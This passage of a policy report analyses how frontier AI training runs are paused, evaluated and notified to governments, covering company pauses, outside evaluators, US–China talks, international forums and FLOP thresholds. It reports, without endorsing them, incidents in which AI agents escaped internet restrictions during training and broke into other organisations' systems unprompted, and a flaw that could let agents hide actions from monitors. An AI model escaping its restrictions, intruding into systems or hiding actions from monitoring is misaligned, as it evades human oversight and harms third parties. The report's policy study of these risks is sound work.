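| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Hugging Face incident; signs that its Astra model had critical hacking ability |
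| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold on 18 August, with no end date | More evidence needed that the model would behave as intended |
| OpenAI | One run, which it abandoned | Permanently | An agent got round internet restrictions on 20 September |
| OpenAI | All other training of its most capable models | Until 1 October | The same incident |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Time to improve security and alignment |

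OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system added about 20% to the computation used by the model activity it monitored. The company also required stronger isolation for any work in which a model runs its own code, which kept a significant number of projects on hold. Altman wrote that the industry needed shared safety standards but that OpenAI was acting alone for the moment, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). OpenAI released Astra in early September, so the pause did not delay the product for long.

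The September pause was broader. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run in which the incident occurred and decided never to resume training that model. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested its defences. The abandoned run is a rare result that would count as "stopped" on the outcome scale, though OpenAI remained free to train a similar model. When OpenAI resumed training, it made a lasting modification by cutting off internet access during frontier training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Reports of the restart do not make clear whether the large run on hold since August has begun.

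OpenAI's run did not stop automatically as planned. Staff were unsure whether to end it, and did so about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. An outside body that learned of the problem from a letter could not have intervened in time.

Outside advice probably had little to do with OpenAI's pauses. Its models had broken into other companies' systems, and another escape could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. The changes protected OpenAI as well as others, just as the sediment gates at Xayaburi protected the dam's builder as well as its neighbours. Still, the pauses show that a leading developer can interrupt frontier training for weeks and then continue, which weakens the claim that any delay would be ruinous.

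Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint because no particular incident forced it. Amodei announced it on 30 November in a second essay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making its models more capable to projects that included alignment. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A delay of that length would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But a company may recover some of that time, since staff can keep improving the training method and data while the run waits.

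Nine months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause even if other companies did not. A company can therefore do more or less than its written policy requires.

Google and SpaceX do not appear to have announced comparable delays for safety. Google postponed its new flagship Gemini model by two months, but The Business Times attributes this to disappointing performance in areas such as coding. The postponement was longer than Anthropic's planned delay and was not a response to outside concern. A consultation body that had criticised the model that summer could easily have claimed credit for the postponement.

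### Letting outsiders in

Of their promises, companies most clearly kept the one to admit evaluators. On 15 October, a little over a month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

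Such access has already produced findings that the companies might not have volunteered. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had uncovered several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. In November, METR used internal data and interviews at Anthropic to estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

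Evaluators of this kind could give a consultation body the information it most lacks. An evaluator who has seen the test results and the training schedule can describe the risk more precisely than a developer has reason to, provided the company does not control what the evaluator reports. At present, companies set much of the evaluation's scope and can remove sensitive details. The evaluators' public reports do not replace notifying other governments, and evaluators cannot delay a training run under these arrangements.

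### An order that the company could not refuse

Anthropic reacted very differently to a legal order. When the US issued a directive in June 2026 on foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic obeyed it the same day. The government did not have to persuade Anthropic that the danger was real or wait for its rivals to comply.

The order lasted less than a month and left the models in existence. It restricted people by nationality, which does little about a model that escapes from a test environment. The company acted quickly because the order was legally binding, but that did not guarantee that the order addressed the risk. A consultation body could have asked the government to explain its reasoning and presented the case of the foreign users, who had no say.

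### Restraint or positioning?

Sceptics believe that the calls for a slowdown served the companies' own interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A leader benefits if all competitors slow equally, because it keeps its lead. The investor David Sacks also quickly questioned Amodei's motives.

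Later events only partly fit this interpretation. A company that only wanted to preserve its lead would ask for a joint slowdown and keep training until it got one. But Anthropic postponed its run without any promise from its rivals, and OpenAI paused in August before anyone had offered to pause with it. Neither company would have had reason to do this in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

They may, however, have faced different payoffs. Anthropic had sold shares for the first time on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest offering on record, and announced the delay eleven days later. Its share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. Share prices move for many reasons, so one day's rise cannot show that investors welcomed the delay, but it suggests that the delay did not frighten them. If customers and investors reward a reputation for safety, a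 company can delay a run out of self-interest, and a consultation body could use that motive by publishing which developers had followed its advice.

Amodei's second essay fits both interpretations. In it, he calls for compulsory testing and for rules that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Such a law would bind Anthropic, but also competitors that are less prepared for it. He also rejects a halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. A foreign government that wanted a particular training run abandoned would probably be refused for the same reasons.

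Outsiders also can do little to check how much Anthropic gave up. If the company would not have been ready to start in November, the true delay is shorter than six weeks. The METR employees inside the company may be able to find out, but they would need permission to publish schedule details.

Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Extending it after a rival had released a stronger model would be much more convincing evidence of restraint than the first six weeks.

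## What existing intergovernmental AI forums can do and have done

Amodei's plan for slowing AI development ends with an agreement between governments, and governments already discuss AI in many forums. None of these forums requires a developer or its home government to announce a training run before it begins. Most of them deal with later events, such as an accident or the release of a model.

### The American–Chinese incident channel

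The United States and China are home to nearly all the leading AI developers, so a forum that includes both has obvious advantages. President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government then published its own account of what he and President Trump had agreed. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents, in a passage reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has almost the same wording. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, while the Chinese ministry calls it AI.

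Neither statement defines an incident, names the officials at each end or gives a date for opening the channel. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had come closest to naming a threshold. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), he said before the summit that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

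The American and Chinese governments both have a good reason to want such a channel. In the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems without anyone telling them to. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in the Straits Times, pointed out that if an agent got into either country's sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking. Neither wants a conflict by mistake, so a truthful warning helps both. But the warning alone might not be enough, because a government that had attacked would also want to call it an accident. The other side would want evidence, such as logs of what the agent did.

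The channel reports events after they happen and gives no notice of planned runs. Suppose an American company begins a 90-day training run on 1 March, and on 10 April an agent running on a partly trained version of the model breaks into a hospital network in Shanghai. If the channel works well, Beijing might hear about it on 11 April, after 41 days of training, and could then raise questions about the remaining 49. If nothing goes wrong, the channel carries no message, and Beijing may learn of the model only when the company releases it.

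Even the April warning depends on Washington knowing about the break-in. The technology policy specialist Paul Triolo told the American broadcaster VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought technical staff would have to run the channel, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, Beijing would not hear about an agent that only got around its restrictions during training.

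Trump has also rejected the openness that prior consultation would require. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after the September summit he told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was leading China by at least a year. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added. If his estimate is right, the race models partly counter his objection, since revealing a wide gap can calm a race. But those models treat disclosure as information about who is ahead, and a government may also fear that it would show rivals how to catch up.

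### What the November talks added

Beijing had confirmed an AI dialogue with Washington after Trump's visit to China in May, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming talks as the first on AI between the two countries under Trump. The September statements then promised a further exchange in or by November.

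In a speech that month, Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The exchange could also be useful during training, because a developer can run many of the same tests on a partly trained model. But Bessent tied it to release, by which time the company has already spent the money on training.

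Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xi called for closer communication about AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

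The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. Without a text, nobody can say exactly what would break it. The agreement also concerns how armies use AI, so a military laboratory could honour it and still train any model. Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working.

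American export controls affect Chinese training far more directly than the dialogue does. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The restriction didn't require China's agreement, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to it. A developer that can't rent enough chips has to train a smaller model or take longer.

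### Calling states together when a threshold is crossed

On 21 September, shortly before Xi's visit, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement that is more ambitious about institutions. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 first signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

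A body with that last power would be a consultation body of sorts, since it could bring governments together but not forbid anything. However, its trigger would come late, because a developer can measure a capability only by testing an existing model, whereas it can calculate a run's total FLOP before starting. The developer may forecast some abilities from smaller models, but a forecast would not count as crossing the threshold.

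Suppose the same 90-day run starts on 1 March, and a test on 15 April finds that the model can help a beginner make a biological weapon. If the states meet a month later, two-thirds of the training that remained after the test will be over. They could still discuss how the company should protect the weights, whether it should release the model and what it should do differently next time. A meeting called because of the run's planned size could have taken place in January, but the states would have had no test results to discuss.

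The Call does not mention training, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that it does not outright suggest a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the Call creates no new agency, specifies no thresholds and sets up no compulsory testing, all of which governments would have to negotiate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea of the institution on the day of the launch.

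The countries that did not sign the Dutch government's call for control of frontier AI matter more to training than those that did. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the absentees. Britain's absence may not mean opposition, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Among the signatories, the United Arab Emirates could host a frontier training run, because OpenAI and its partners announced a very large data centre there in 2025. Most of the others can raise concerns at meetings but have no legal power over the leading developers.

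### The United Nations

Of these forums, the UN has the widest membership and the least access to developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report based on existing research. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments, companies and others. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, so their remit excludes training runs in defence laboratories.

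The panel's independent scientists might notice a flaw in a safety test that every developer relies on. But the panel has no right to see a company's unpublished results, and its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. A developer could complete four 90-day runs between yearly reports. The panel is therefore better placed to change what governments think about a type of training than to comment on a particular run.

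The United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the panel's members when the General Assembly approved them 117 to 2 in February 2026. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. China, by contrast, wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, a position its foreign ministry spokesman repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China risks little by supporting this position while no UN body has power over its developers.

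The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose binding duties on every member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. At a high-level meeting on 23 September, the Council's guests focused on accidents and testing. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the scientific panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Amodei proposed notifying other countries of incidents that matter to global security, and creating systems that let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full records of their agents' actions. Verification could eventually cover training, but nobody in Xinhua's account asked for advance notice of a run.

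Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI's risks. The deadline may prompt governments to act, but the secretary-general cannot make them meet it. The call also does not oblige developers to tell anyone about the models they train in the meantime.

### Testing each other's methods

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network, which does not include China, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, a name that describes its work more closely. The institutes compare ways of testing models and have run joint exercises to see whether they get similar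 results. Their first exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could already download.

The network gives its members no right to inspect each other's developers. An earlier statement on safety testing, which the UK government published after its 2023 AI summit, had already left oversight of testing to home governments. Each government recognised its growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in its own country, and other countries could help "as appropriate". Kenya can therefore help design a test for dangerous biological knowledge, but it needs the cooperation of the US government or the company to run that test on an unreleased American model.

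Individual institutes have had more effect than the network. In 2025 the American institute found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day, although the institute could not order it to. However, the institute worked directly with OpenAI, which wanted the flaws fixed for its own sake, and the fix concerned a product's safeguards rather than a training run.

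The G7, a group of large democracies that includes the United States, has also concentrated on finished models. At the June 2026 summit in Evian, its leaders asked officials to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that they also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. Such a scheme might make allies less willing to criticise how companies train those models. Cambodia similarly went from objecting to the Don Sahong dam to buying its electricity.

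Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. If countries divide into groups that depend on either American or Chinese technology, each group may find it harder to object to its own supplier's training runs than to the rival supplier's.

Six countries, among them France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but agreed on no deadlines or common limits on risk. The wording gives signatories much the same discretion as "as appropriate" did in the Seoul commitments. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A government that wanted to discuss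 a training run with OpenAI could use its contacts among the signatories, but the promises do not oblige the company to raise the subject first.

### Regional bodies

Regional organisations have produced one treaty and several sets of guidance, and the treaty mostly does not cover training. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed, but the treaty binds signatories only once they ratify it. China did not sign. Parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI. They must also address AI risks from other companies.

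The convention exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with those rights. It also leaves out national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. It normally doesn't cover a training run that stays inside a company's data centre. It might apply if an agent escaped from such a run and stole personal data, but only once the harm had begun. The parties could raise such a case at their meetings, where they discuss how to apply the convention and can make recommendations.

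The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024. It advises organisations to assess risks and decide how much human oversight a system needs. The African Union's continental AI strategy, from the same year, is mostly about skills, data, infrastructure and the use of AI for development. Neither organisation has a procedure for commenting on a training run. Among their members, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa have each gone further by signing the Call for Control.

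European Union law comes closest to covering training itself. The EU's AI Act requires developers it covers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP of training computation, which can be well before training ends. But the Commission is a regulator that can impose fines, not a consultation body, and developers have no duty to discuss their plans with other countries.

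### The forums compared

| Forum | Members, and who is outside | What sets it in motion | What members must disclose | Role in training | Recorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Only the two countries | Agreed meetings | Nothing specified | None stated | Exchanges of views |
| US–China incident channel | Only the two countries | An incident, still undefined | Not yet specified | Only if an incident happens during a run | No announced use |
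| UN scientific panel | 40 experts; the United States voted against their appointment | A yearly report | Nothing | Can assess research on it | Scientific advice |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | A yearly meeting | Nothing | None specific | Discussion |
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission; not the United States or China | For the proposed institution, a capability threshold | Nothing yet | None stated | Support from Guterres; no institution yet |
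| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies; not the United States, China, Google or Meta | Serious incidents | Alerts, by voluntary promise | No common limits on risk | Promises to share alerts and allow testing |
| Safety institute network | Ten founding members; not China | Joint projects | Nothing compulsory | None | Shared testing methods |
| G7 | Seven large democracies; not China | Summits | Nothing | None | Studies of economic effects |
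| Council of Europe convention | European and other signatories; not China | Meetings of the parties | How they apply the treaty | Mostly exempt | A legal text; no known effect on training |
| ASEAN and African Union | Southeast Asian and African states | No procedure for individual models | Nothing | None | Guidance for members |

None of the texts and reports described here records a forum changing a developer's training plans. OpenAI and Anthropic attributed their delays to their own incidents and their need to improve security and alignment, rather than to any forum. The absence of recorded changes does not show that the forums tried to constrain training and failed, because they do not receive the plans and so have had nothing specific to object to.

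### Can a thin channel gain substance?

Critics think this is far too little. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, called the September proposals "excellent first steps" but asked for independent, binding oversight. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) also urged governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, until research has made it safe. None of the forums has a procedure for making that demand, which concerns how companies develop models. Brakel also wanted countries to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

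Defenders of the talks reply that they are a first step. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before something goes wrong. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, agreed that dialogue could build confidence, but thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

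The record of talks between the US and China gives the defenders some support. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that when the two countries first held talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, American officials complained about China's misuse of AI and Chinese officials about American restrictions. Four people who attended told the *Los Angeles Times* that the Chinese delegation had dismissed fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical. Yet that November the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, called this "a breaking of the seal" in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

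The agreement probably required little change from either side, since neither is known to have wanted to let AI control its nuclear weapons, which would make it shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues. Progress also stopped when the American government changed. Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but the new administration showed little interest until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. That alarm seems to have done more to revive the talks than any established practice of dialogue.

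During the Cold War, communication between the United States and the Soviet Union grew over a longer period, from an emergency hotline to regular notice of planned missile launches 25 years later. They set up the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other of some missile test launches. A 1988 agreement extended this to all launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, with at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. Neither side could forbid the other's launch, and 24 hours left almost no time to discuss it.

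Channels can also fail when relations are worst. The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea and in the air. China suspended them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. If an AI channel closed for 20 months, several generations of models could appear before it reopened. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, but will last only if both sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange.

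There is also more reason to announce a missile test than a training run. A test launch can look like the start of a nuclear attack, so the country that announces it makes itself safer. From outside, a training run looks like a data centre using electricity, so its owner gains little by announcing it and may help a rival. Mistrust between the United States and China further discourages such notices. Sullivan says Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap, and Trump accuses China of wanting to stop American progress.

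Incidents during training might give governments their own reason to disclose more. In September, an agent got around internet restrictions during one of OpenAI's training runs. If a similar agent reached another country's power grid, that country's government would have to decide within hours whether to believe it was an accident. The decision would be easier if the government already knew about the run, which company was responsible and whom to call.

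## Whether a training run can be notified in time

A foreign government would learn about a training run in time only if someone had to announce it before it began, in terms that outsiders could understand and check. Several laws now require developers to report on their models, but nearly all of these reports go to a domestic authority, and most are due only when the model is ready for use.

### Who must already give notice

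The European Union comes closest to requiring advance notice. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm across the Union, if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or expecting to reach it, estimate the computation and explain their method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

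The word "expecting" matters because developers reserve chips long before they use them. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the duty therefore applies during the planning phase. In the earlier example of a 90-day run from 1 March, the Commission should hear about the run before it starts. If the company failed to foresee the total, it would have to notify the Commission by about day 17, having passed 10^25 FLOP on the third day. In either case, the company need not wait for a reply, because the Act has no standstill period.

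Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI (July 30 2026)* (2026) shows that the Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. An American developer can therefore be required to notify a foreign authority. But it may not have to do so for a model it keeps for its own use, and the Act exempts military AI. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it keeps trade secrets confidential. It may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under special agreements, but it has no duty to tell countries such as India or Brazil about a run.

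Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, as SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* explains. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. When the Commission proposed the amendment, the technology lobby group CCIA complained that it did not raise the "outdated" compute threshold, according to Euronews (2025).

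Two American states regulate frontier developers, and neither requires notice before training. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new model, a summary of its risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect in January 2027. Companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours under New York's law and, in most cases, within 15 days under California's.

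China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply only when a company offers a service to the Chinese public. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for better monitoring of AI risks but do not require developers to announce training.

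In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report ongoing and planned training runs above 10^26 operations, together with their security measures and test results. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on activities planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

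| Rule | When notice is due | Who receives it | What other governments see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Within two weeks of reaching or foreseeing 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | The list of models; more only under special agreements |
| California's SB 53 | By release; regular summaries on internal use | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Published documents |
| New York's RAISE Act | By release; after incidents (from 2027) | The public; a state office | Published documents |
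| China's 2023 rules | Before a public launch | Cyberspace Administration | Published lists of approved services |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | While planning and during training | Commerce Department | Nothing, unless Washington chose to share it |

A consultation body would need either to receive notices directly or to have a promise from these authorities to pass theirs on. The American order shows that a home government can ask for plans six months ahead, but also that a duty created by presidential order can disappear quickly.

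### How much time there is

The thresholds are low compared with what a modern cluster can compute. The table below shows how a developer would reach them with the 100,000 chips from the earlier example, at the same $2 per chip-hour. The last column gives a 2025 forecast by researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, with a 90% confidence interval.

| Threshold | Training time | Cost of the chips | Models above it by the end of 2028 |
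|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | $14 million | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | $139 million | 45 to 148 |

Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the lower threshold by June 2025. A consultation body that discussed all of them would soon spend most of its time on models well behind the frontier. To see only the leading runs, it would have to raise its threshold regularly as those runs got larger.

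The 90-day run in the example is short by the standards of international consultation:

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Notice of a Russian or American missile launch | At least 24 hours |
| EU deadline for notifying a model | 2 weeks |
| Notice of a large military exercise under the Vienna Document | At least 42 days |
| Training run in the example | 90 days |
| Comments on a draft Antarctic evaluation | 90 days |
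| Fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far | About 4 months |
| Prior consultation on a Mekong dam | 6 months |
| Fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre | 12 months |

The construction times come from Epoch AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses them to work out how much notice a state should give before leaving a treaty that limits training. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The members want to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country, so Finke recommends a notice period of four months, equal to the fastest construction time so far.

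Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty. It is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that the political scientist Barbara Koremenos and a colleague had analysed, so most of those agreements require longer. START required six months' notice of withdrawal, and its successor, New START, required three. However, a state leaving a treaty is very different from a company starting a training run. The comparison gives a sense of what governments consider reasonable, but it doesn't show how long experts would need to assess a run.

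Waiting for a consultation can also use up a developer's lead. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. An American developer that finished its preparations and then waited six months would lose most of that lead if Chinese developers continued at full speed. Giving notice six months before it expected to be ready would avoid the delay.

Companies have to order chips, arrange electricity and find a site long before training starts, and these decisions fix the approximate size of the largest run they can carry out. But they may choose the training data and methods only weeks beforehand. An early notice would therefore be vague about the risks, and waiting for the details might leave little time for discussion. The Xayaburi dam posed a similar problem, but an AI developer's technical plans change much faster than a dam's.

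Companies can announce a training run's starting date in advance when they want to. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the pre-training of its next frontier model until January, which gave every government at least a month's warning. Anthropic made the announcement to explain the delay and did not invite foreign governments to comment on the run.

### What counts as one run

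A duty to notify needs a clear act to which it applies, and training is becoming harder to divide into separate acts. Suppose a company does the following over a year:

| Step | FLOP in this step | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trains a base model | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Improves it by reinforcement learning | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Updates it with more reinforcement learning | 6 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
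| Trains a smaller model on its outputs | 5 × 10^24 | Depends on the rule |

None of these steps exceeds 10^26 FLOP by itself, but the first two together do. California's law counts the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together. The last step is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Distillation can transfer much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the computation, so a rule that ignores the large model's training will make the small one look harmless. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 expressly covered distilled models.

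EU guidelines treat all of one company's work on a model as a single lifecycle that begins with the large pre-training run. This gives the Commission a clear starting point, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the guidelines also cover modifications. But the most dangerous abilities may appear at the third step, months after the company sent its notice, and the two-week rule does not clearly require a second notice then. A consultation body could ask for one whenever a developer plans to increase a model's total computation by, say, 25%. In the example, both courses of reinforcement learning would require a new notice, since each adds 50% to the running total.

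Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of this went to the final training runs of its released models. The rest went mostly to experiments and unreleased models. Researchers may discover through a hundred small experiments how to train a much better model with the same number of chips, but no single experiment would justify an international meeting.

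AI systems now speed up this research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. The most concrete evidence that Anthropic let METR publish is a combined index of benchmark scores. The index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation, and thought that Anthropic's use of AI in research now accounted for most of it.

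If that is right, a fixed FLOP threshold will miss more and more of the abilities that matter. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a particular ability by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^26 in a year, and would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in slightly more than three years. If progress were twice as fast, so that the computation needed fell by eight-ninths each year, it would fall below the threshold in about a year and a half.

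METR's estimate is uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive, but people are bad at judging their own productivity. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The acceleration may also be temporary. The essay *METR Time Horizons* suggests that if recent gains come from scaling up reinforcement learning, developers probably cannot continue that scaling for much more than a year. Large increases in computation would then matter more again, which would make a FLOP threshold more useful.

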